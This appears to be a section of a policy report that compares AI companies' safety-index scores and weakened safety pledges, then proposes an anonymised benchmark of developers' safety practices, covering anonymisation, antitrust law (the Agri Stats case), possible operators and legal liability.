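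The table compares these scores with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out in December 2025 and did not include Mistral.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the summer survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Yes |
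| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | No |

The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and the three lowest-scoring companies failed. Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI's grade, for example, dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, from just above the 2.3 boundary to just below it.

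The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For example, a company that protects its models well against theft but never says how will get little credit.

The reviewers' own views may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject this policy position while following every safety practice on the list. However, a stricter panel would lower every company's grade, so the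 reviewers' views are more a reason to doubt the failing marks than the companies' ranking.

Both comparisons put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they are not fully independent. For the domain of safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected, and did only the grading itself. The comparisons disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores them almost equally, at 21% and 20%, while the institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall. SaferAI attributes the difference to Meta's framework making more explicit commitments, and to broader comparisons also counting things like published safety research. A company could therefore quote whichever comparison rates it higher.

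### Who answered the survey

The five companies that answered the summer survey were the five with the highest scores. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with good practices may be more willing to answer, and such selective participation makes the results of voluntary benchmarks look better than practice across the industry. Part of the pattern also comes from the index itself, which includes answering the survey among its ten indicators for information sharing.

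If reviewers gave all ten indicators in the domain the same weight, a company that got an A instead of an F on that one would gain 0.4 points in the domain and about 0.07 overall. Z.ai, in fifth place, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, so the indicator alone could easily have decided which of them came fifth. It could not have put the other four ahead of Alibaba Cloud, because the lowest of them, Meta, led it by 0.45.

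Answering the survey also helps a company by giving reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies with a public whistleblowing policy, which covers how staff can report safety concerns and how they are protected if they do. Meta and Google DeepMind got some credit because they had described their policies in the survey or published related material. A company that had an equally good internal policy but disclosed nothing about it would have got no credit.

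A company can also attract criticism for an answer that its rivals avoided giving, as the hospitals that reported a gap to Leapfrog did. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its own use of new models. It said that outsiders had finished some tests only after staff were already using the model widely. The reviewers treated this as a weakness in the industry's practice, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate such risks earlier, although the other companies may do the same or worse.

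Participation did not grow between the winter edition and the summer edition, which is the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in the winter survey. Five also took part in summer, but the number of companies covered rose from eight to nine, so the share fell from 63% to 56%. xAI answered in winter but not in summer, so at least one of the summer respondents must have been new. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the early surveys had met with little or no interest and that the present level of participation "shows that they care". The long-term trend supports him, but it may have levelled off.

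Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, so the survey alone would leave the true adoption rate of any practice uncertain by as much as 44 percentage points. The institute reduces this uncertainty by also using public evidence about those four, but it has little such evidence for practices that developers rarely discuss in public.

Mistral, which ranks ninth and last, objects to the method. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download, adapt and fit with whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also considers it a risk in itself for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports a similar objection and Tegmark's reply that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. It adds that the three Chinese companies in the index also release open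 models. Those companies rank fifth, sixth and eighth.

Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a developer prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is hardly possible once people have the model on their own computers. But most of the low marks have little to do with openness. A company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Mistral had promised to publish a framework, but it had not done so. The safeguards indicator is in the current harms domain, and leaving out that whole domain would raise Mistral's overall score from 0.33 to at most 0.40, which is still a fail.

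### Have the developers become more alike?

The gap between the companies in the index has widened, though it should be narrowing if publishing scores made low scorers catch up. Among the eight companies in both editions, which leaves out the newly added Mistral, the difference between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 to 2.19, and the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. The top three companies' scores hardly changed. The average for the other five fell from 1.08 to 0.84, even though Meta's score rose.

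Regression to the mean would have pulled the scores together, so it can't explain why they moved apart, but a change in the measure could. In the summer edition, the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. These changes can't explain much of xAI's fall of 0.52 points. xAI failed current harms in both editions, and a drop within the range of an F could account for at most about a fifth of the loss. Its grades fell in every other domain except existential safety, where it had already failed. Its information sharing grade fell from a C to a D in the edition in which it stopped answering the survey.

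The results do not support the idea that an index that names companies soon gets the weakest ones to catch up, but half a year is a short time for a company to change its practices, and two editions are too few to show a trend. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may well know of such discussions, but he chairs the organisation that runs the index, and discussions may not lead to changes in practice.

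Scores can hide how widely a particular practice has spread, so it also helps to look at practices one at a time. The clearest case is the safety framework. Anthropic published an early one in 2023. At the Seoul summit the following year, a group of companies promised governments that they would each publish one, and the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had done so. Six other signatories had not, including Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

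In this case, a joint public promise did more than law or comparison to start companies writing safety frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings date from the same year as the summit and could only score frameworks that companies had already written. But the companies most willing to sign may have been those that already meant to write a framework, so the promise may have reflected their plans as much as it changed them.

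Law seems to matter more for what has happened since. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines for complying with American and European laws approached. The indexes contained criticism of the same frameworks over the same period. We can't separate the two influences from the timing, as with the Dutch water companies, which faced a benchmark and the threat of privatisation at once. But all five companies would have had legal reasons to write more detailed documents even without an index.

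A newer practice may be spreading by example. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported at the time. OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of them, according to thezvi's AI newsletter, *AI #197*. Anthropic's announcement seems to have prompted OpenAI's decision faster than any index has changed a practice. It is too early to say how much these evaluators will be able to see.

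Other practices have hardly spread. A *human uplift trial* measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause serious harm, and none of the nine companies in the index has run one on its current flagship model. Almost none gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and when outsiders do test models, the developer often pays them. These practices cost more than writing a policy, and their results can delay a product. This pattern fits the evidence from households, which changed their habits after comparison with their neighbours but seldom bought insulation.

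The six companies have converged in one respect, their policies on military use, because four of them dropped their bans. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually gave up these bans and sought defence work, as xAI and Mistral already did. People disagree about whether such a ban makes AI safer, and Anthropic still refuses some uses, such as domestic surveillance. But a reader who saw only that the six companies' policies had become more similar might have assumed that xAI and Mistral had adopted bans too.

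### Weakened pledges and clauses about competitors

The most important promise in the early frameworks was to pause training or release of a model if it approached a defined level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic removed its commitment in the third version of its policy, in February 2026, and now says only that it will consider a pause under conditions that depend partly on its competitors. One reviewer for the index thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

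SaferAI compared successive versions of two other frameworks and found smaller wording changes in the same direction. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August, xAI had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to say that it "may" notify the authorities. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils with a role in safety decisions. The next version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body to hold responsible.

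A company may weaken a promise without becoming less careful. It may have learned that the first version was impractical, or cut details from the document while keeping the procedure. Anthropic published a long explanation of why it had changed its mind, but when a company gives no reasons, as SaferAI notes, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or become less careful.

Several frameworks also let a developer relax if its rivals do. The clauses work in different ways:

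- Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta's model would not cross it.
- Google DeepMind's third version allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds only a little risk compared with competitors' models.
- The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored said that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had reached the same level of capability, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.
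- OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, according to a reviewer for the index.

A serious argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company that withholds a similar model prevents little harm and loses customers to a less careful rival. The Frontier Model Forum has made a version of this argument, warning that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

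Clauses that allow a developer to match its weakest competitor can weaken safeguards overall if every developer uses them. Suppose three developers each have such a clause, and their safeguards have strengths of 80, 60 and 40 on some scale. The weakest developer becomes the benchmark for the other two, which may both go down to 40. The three have then converged, but their average has fallen from 60 to 40.

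A clause about small additions to risk can have the same effect more slowly. If developers take turns releasing models, each with 5% more risk than the riskiest one already available, every increase might seem negligible, but the fifteenth model will carry more than twice the original risk.

These clauses allow a developer to relax its precautions but don't require it to, so the worst case need not happen. Companies also have other reasons for caution, including the law, their reputation and their staff's convictions. But plans to slow down now depend on rivals too. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same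 time on terms that others could verify. None offered to go first, a problem Gunningham also described among chemical firms.

The indexes did not prevent the retreat, and their scores barely reflect it. Between winter and summer, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B−. Its framework had the most detailed thresholds and risk tiers, and it had added outside reviews. A reviewer could reasonably think that this outweighed the lost promise. Still, a company that reads only its grade would conclude that dropping the promise had done it no harm. An average over many items can rise while the most important item gets worse, and a count of practices would have the same defect unless it reported that item separately.

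Published comparisons can also influence whether developers invoke clauses of this kind, because a developer that wants to do so has to show what its competitors are doing. A reliable benchmark reporting that ten of twelve developers had a certain safeguard would make it harder to claim that rivals had abandoned it, but a figure of two of twelve would give those two an excuse to drop it.

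## How an anonymised benchmark of AI developers could be built

Nearly all comparisons of AI developers score companies by name, so an anonymised benchmark would have to be built from scratch. The design proposed below borrows from the BSIMM, competition law, and papers on auditing and reporting in AI. Nobody has tried these parts together, and the design's survey results are invented.

### One practice from definition to publication

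A definition of outside testing before release, for example, has to specify who tests, when, and which model, because a developer that once hired a consultant for a week could truthfully answer yes to "Do outsiders test your models?" A usable definition might be "Before the developer offered its most capable model of the past year to the public, people who neither work for the developer nor own part of it tested the model for dangerous abilities and gave their results to whoever decided on the release."

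This definition leaves out use inside the company, which can become widespread before outsiders have finished testing, as happened at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. The proposed list therefore has a second item on whether outsiders finished testing before wide internal use. A third item covers whether the testers may publish their findings without the developer's approval.

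As evidence, the assessor asks for three dated records: when the testers got access, what they reported, and how the people who approved the release used the report. The assessor reads these at the developer's offices, takes no copies, and talks to the testers separately. Each item then scores 1 or 0. A developer may answer "not applicable" only if it released no model that year. The operator counts a refusal to answer as missing, not as a 0.

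Suppose the operator invites ten developers and nine take part.

| Item | Follow it | Do not | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model before its public release | 7 | 2 | 7 or more of 9 |
| Outsiders finished before staff used it widely | 4 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
| Testers may publish without the developer's approval | 1 | 8 | 2 or fewer of 9 |

The operator also reports that one invited developer did not answer, so readers can work out that four or five of the ten meet the second item. Each member privately receives its own three marks alongside the published figures. The operator gives exact numbers only when at least three members meet an item and at least three do not.

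### Keeping answers anonymous in a small group

Suppose 5 of 9 developers follow a practice, a tenth joins, and the next edition reports 6 of 10. If no other answer has changed, readers can tell that the newcomer follows the practice, just as they could tell from a count of 5 that it does not.

Members can work out even more, because they know their own answers. If only two of nine lack a practice and those two share their answers, they know that the other seven all have it. If the smaller group has three members, two of them who share their answers know only that one of the other seven is like them, which is why the minimum is three. The drawback of this minimum is greatest for rare practices. A member that lacks a common practice and reads "7 or more of 9" still learns that it is in a small minority. But "2 or fewer" could mean that two members follow a practice or that none do, and a manager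 wondering whether a new practice is feasible would like to know if anyone already follows it.

Readers can also use public documents to work out companies' answers. If an anonymised benchmark of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index reported that exactly two had a whistleblowing policy, public or internal, readers would know that the two were Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies are public, and that the other seven had none. Before publication, the operator should compare each count with what the developers have already said about themselves. This takes staff time, and the operator will sometimes withhold a figure that would have passed the minimum.

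Publishing only bands, such as 0–2, 3–6 and 7 or more, makes subtraction harder but doesn't always prevent it. If one newcomer joins, nobody else changes, and a practice moves from the middle band to the top one, then exactly six members followed it before and the newcomer is the seventh. The operator could also wait until it can add three newcomers to the figures together. If each of the three has an 80% chance of following a practice, there is still a 52% chance that all three give the same answer (0.8³ + 0.2³), and an exact count would then reveal each one's answer. Using both bands and batches works better, but the AI Safety Index added only one company between its last two editions, so the first newcomer in a batch might wait years.

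The benchmark could also add random error to every count. Under a common version of this method, a reader who thought a newcomer equally likely to say yes or no could become at most 73% sure of its answer from one published count. But the typical error would be about 1.4 firms, or 16 percentage points in a group of nine, and the protection weakens with each further figure published about the same firm. Bands are probably better for a pool this small, since a reader at least knows that they are correct.

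Delaying publication also helps keep developers anonymous. If a developer releases a model in March and a count changes in April, readers can guess who caused the change. If the operator collects evidence after each release but publishes once a year, several developers will usually have released models between reports, which makes a change harder to trace to one of them. However, some figures will then describe models that their developers have already replaced.

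Software can add up encrypted answers so that nobody sees any single one, but an assessor then has nothing to check, so somebody still has to see the named answers. The proposal relies on a trusted holder, a single organisation that keeps the scorecards, lets no member see another's, and destroys working notes after each edition. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest a similar arrangement for safety reports, in which other developers receive some information without names and government bodies that can protect it receive the names. They warn that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran, so the holder should leave descriptive comments out of the public report. A single holder is also an obvious target for hackers and for lawyers seeking evidence.

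### Competition law

Competitors that exchange information can end up competing less, even if they never agree to. American authorities once spelled out which exchanges they would leave alone. In a policy statement from the 1990s, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge surveys of health care prices and wages, except in extraordinary circumstances, if they met these conditions:

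- A third party ran the survey, such as a government agency, a university or a trade association.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to every figure, none accounted for more than 25% of it, and nobody could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

A yearly count of nine developers' practices could meet all three, since each answer makes up 11% of the count. But the promise covered only health care, and it no longer exists. The Department of Justice withdrew it in February 2023, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), and the Federal Trade Commission did the same later that year, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Navigating the Changing Landscape* (2023).

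In December 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had no draft at that point, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC wants views on information and data sharing, among other subjects. The withdrawal did not make exchanges that met the old conditions illegal, but their organisers lost the assurance that the government would not sue.

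#### The Agri Stats case

The US government sued one benchmarking company, Agri Stats. The company collected prices, costs and output from American meat processors' accounting systems and sent each processor reports comparing it with its rivals. Its customers accounted for more than 90% of the country's broiler chicken sales, according to Economic Liberties, an anti-monopoly group. A pork executive summarised the company's advice as "Just raise your price," according to the complaint, which is reprinted in Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026).

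Governments usually cite an information exchange as evidence of a secret agreement, such as price fixing. In the Agri Stats case they challenged the exchange itself, an approach that WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) calls rare. The parties settled in May 2026 without Agri Stats admitting anything, so no court has decided after a trial whether the exchange broke the law. A federal court in Minnesota gave the settlement final approval in September, according to *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (Clough, 2026). The terms bind only Agri Stats, but lawyers already treat them as guidance for other benchmarks, as in *DOJ-Agri Stats Settlement Offers Key Benchmarking Lessons* (Katerberg and Ortega Alvarez, 2026).

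The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the settlement, names the features that make an exchange risky. The table compares Agri Stats' reports with the proposed benchmark.

| Risky feature | Agri Stats' reports | Proposed benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive subjects | Prices, output, costs and profit margins | Safety practices, without prices, release dates or plans |
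| Fine detail | Single products, plants and companies | Counts across all members |
| Recent data | As little as six days old | At least three months old |
| Reliable data | Audited, from accounting systems | Checked by assessors |
| One-sided access | Meat processors only | Free to everyone |

Only reliability counts against the proposal. Assessors make a benchmark worth reading because readers can trust its data, but the Department regards that trust as a reason why competitors can use an exchange to coordinate. The remedy is to be strict about the other four factors. Items should cover only what a developer has done, not what it intends to do. The benchmark therefore could not include questions about when a company plans to release its next model or whether it is about to pause, which are among the things outsiders most want to know.

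The Department also says that sharing efficient practices can help weaker firms catch up, but may discourage innovation if rivals can quickly copy whatever works. A count of the developers that have a practice reduces this problem because it doesn't show how they do it.

Under the settlement, Agri Stats may no longer issue its sales reports. Its other reports may not rank or name contributors, though Agri Stats may tell a contributor which quarter of the group it falls in. Where a report covers at least half of national sales, each average must come from at least three processors, with none accounting for more than 70% of the data. The data must be 45 days old on average. These minimums are looser than the old health care ones. But an average for a quarter of the group must include at least three plants, so reporting all four quarters takes at least twelve plants. With nine developers, an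 operator that followed this rule could report averages for thirds but not for quarters.

The ban on naming contributors is harder to fit into the proposal, because a public list of members puts some pressure on other firms to join. Agri Stats is allowed to publish only the estimated share of production that a report covers. Publishing a list of members is probably less risky when the report contains nothing about prices or output, but the operator should get legal advice before recruiting anyone.

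In the Agri Stats case, the government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that the benchmark showed to be low as to cut prices that it showed to be high. After pork processors stopped taking part in the benchmark, pork prices fell by up to 14.7%, allowing for other influences. These estimates come from one side of a case that never went to trial. If they are right, firms responded strongly to a benchmark when catching up with their peers made them money, but most safety practices will not make AI developers money.

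#### Whether safety work needs an exemption

American officials doubt that AI companies need special permission to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. OpenAI's policy chief said much the same about its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The question remains open enough that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a panel of contributors.

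The panel asked about competitors that agree to slow or coordinate new releases. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output. Members of a benchmark agree only to be measured, and each decides alone how to respond to the result, so the legal risk should be much lower. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect exchanges about matters such as loss of control over AI systems and cyber threats. Asianet Newsable describes the bill as covering threats, so it might not protect a count of ordinary safety practices.

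The safest course is to submit the full design to the Justice Department for a *business review*, in which the Department says whether it would currently expect to challenge the plan. The review could delay the first edition by months, and a favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits. Private plaintiffs sued Agri Stats years before the government did.

### Revising the list without breaking the series

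AI developers' practices change faster than those of chemical plants. A test that was demanding last year may be too easy for this year's models. If the operator never revises the list, the adoption rates will increasingly be for obsolete practices. But if it rewrites an item, nobody can compare the new figure with the old one.

Under the proposed rule, an item's definition never changes. If a new definition is needed, the operator retires the item and adds a new one under a new number, measuring both for one edition. Suppose 5 of 10 developers met the old definition of outside testing in the first year. In the second year, 6 meet the old definition and 4 meet a stricter one, and in the third year 5 meet the stricter one. A reader who saw only 5, 4 and 5 would think that practice had worsened and then recovered. With both second-year figures, the reader can see a gain of one developer each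 year, from 5 to 6 on the old definition and then from 4 to 5 on the stricter one. Measuring both also creates extra work for members, who have to supply evidence for two versions of the same item.

The operator can word an item in terms of its purpose and put the technical details in an annex. For example, the item might be "tests of whether the model helps a non-expert make a biological weapon", with the annex listing which methods are good enough this year. The wording then needs changing less often, but the standard in the annex can become easier without anyone noticing. The operator should therefore publish each annex and have outside experts approve it. Members should be able to comment on the list but not vote on it, because they could vote to remove the items they find hardest.

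The operator should keep checking a practice even when every member follows it, perhaps with a shorter request for evidence. The leading developers all made promises to pause and later retreated from them. An operator that stopped asking about these promises once every leading developer had made them would have missed the retreat.

Different items also need checking at different times. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They propose periodic reviews for slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. A benchmark could adopt the first two, checking board oversight once a year and outside testing after each major release, and give the date of the evidence next to each figure. Automated monitoring would cost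 more and add little to yearly counts.

### Possible operators

The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, could probably recruit participants quickly because it already brings competitors together. But an association depends on its members' fees and goodwill, so it would be awkward for it to judge their answers. It might also leave out the developers that outsiders know least about. If only six developers belonged, the rule requiring at least three on each side would allow an exact figure only when they split evenly.

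Independent auditors could check the answers more thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to verify developers' claims using confidential records, staff interviews and access to the models' internals. They define four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust, and recommend the second as the next goal for the leading developers. The first is the most that anyone in the field does now. An auditor could rule out serious deception at the fourth, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Even the first would probably be enough to confirm that outsiders tested a model before its release.

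If developers choose and pay their auditors, however, they can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from its recommendations, but auditors' dependence on clients is a well-known problem in accounting.

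A public body could run the benchmark without depending on developers for money, and a government could pass a law to compel answers. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient of safety reports needs good information security, technical skill, the capacity to act, and independence. But developers may be less open with a regulator, a problem the Dutch water companies warned of when their benchmark became compulsory. A statistical agency might be better than a regulator, since many countries forbid such agencies to pass on company data for enforcement, though it would have to hire people who understand AI testing.

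Under the proposal, outside experts write the list with advice from developers, accredited auditors check the answers, and a university or statistical agency holds the scorecards and publishes the figures. No single organisation then controls the list, the checks and the results, whereas Black Duck controls all three for the BSIMM. This division makes each edition slower and more expensive to produce, and gives more people the chance to leak an answer.

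An operator would also have to persuade developers to join, and Kolt and colleagues expect each to hesitate unless its competitors take part too. The operator could announce that the benchmark will start only when eight have signed. It should make this condition public, because the Agri Stats complaint describes a similar arrangement in which a processor wanted its rivals' data in the pool before contributing its own. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. A member that left after a bad result could then lose the rest of its deposit, but the requirement may deter the most reluctant developers from joining. They also propose that only contributors receive the shared information. Given the Agri Stats case, an operator could apply that rule to private scorecards but should let everyone see the totals.

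### Laws that require reports and audits

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of these incidents each year. This summary is the closest thing in law to an anonymised benchmark of AI developers, but it will count incidents rather than practices. A rise in reported incidents could mean that models have become more dangerous or that developers have become better at noticing and reporting problems.

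The summary will also be hard to anonymise, because few companies build models large enough for the law to cover and journalists often report serious incidents. If the office reports one model theft in a year when one company was in the news for such a theft, readers will know which company it was. Reporting incidents in broad categories would protect the company better, but other developers would learn less.

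Audits could provide checked answers for a benchmark. An Illinois bill, SB 315, covers audits of AI developers. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026 covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

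Neither route produces comparable figures by itself. If six companies hire six auditors who each ask different questions, nobody can add up the answers. An operator could give all the auditors the same short list, such as the three items on outside testing, and ask them to send the results to the trusted holder. This would add little to the cost of an audit already planned. Each company would have to agree to release the answers, and the operator should ask for this consent before the audit begins, because some companies might otherwise agree only after seeing what the auditor found.

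### How peer figures could acquire legal force

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers that sign its safety chapter to a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing severe risks. Suppose a benchmark shows that nine of ten developers have outsiders test their models before release. A regulator could then ask every developer whether it does so, without needing to know in advance which one doesn't. That developer would find it hard to call its framework state of the art.

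If the benchmark showed that few developers follow a practice, this would protect a developer without it less than that developer might expect. The state of the art is what the most advanced organisations do, which is closer to the benchmark's best members than to its median, so it could include a practice that only two of ten follow.

American negligence law reached a similar position in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care but left the court to decide what care requires. Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather warnings that could have sent them to shelter. According to the appeal judge, Learned Hand, only one tug line supplied its boats with radios. He still held the owners liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly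 lagged" in adopting a useful device.

A high adoption rate would help an injured person who sues a developer without the practice, while a low one would help the developer's defence without settling the matter. This would give a developer without the practice a reason to answer honestly, even if its answers stay secret. Suppose 6 of 10 developers follow a practice. If one of the other four falsely claims to follow it, the published figure rises to 7 of 10, and that developer's omission looks worse in court.

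The benchmark gives some members a reason to understate what they do. A developer that follows a burdensome practice but wants to stay free to drop it could answer no, lowering the figure from 6 of 10 to 5. One answer moves the rate by ten percentage points in a pool of ten but by less than one point in the BSIMM's pool of 111, so this temptation is much stronger among AI developers. Assessors, who usually look for practices that a firm claims but doesn't have, would also need to look for practices it has but doesn't mention. This is harder because the firm can withhold the evidence.

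The private scorecard also creates a legal risk for members. If a developer's scorecard shows that it lacked a safeguard most of its peers had, a claimant can argue that its managers knew and did nothing. Some developers might stay out of the benchmark to avoid this, but that would protect them only partly, because the totals are published and a court may ask why the managers didn't read them.

Kolt and colleagues propose a legal *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. For a benchmark, a narrow version could keep scorecards out of court but still let claimants use other records to prove the underlying facts, such as that nobody outside the company tested the model. Without the scorecards, some claimants would lose cases they ought to win. A broader safe harbour that also protected companies from liability for missing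 safeguards would attract more members, but it would give companies without those safeguards much less reason to add them.
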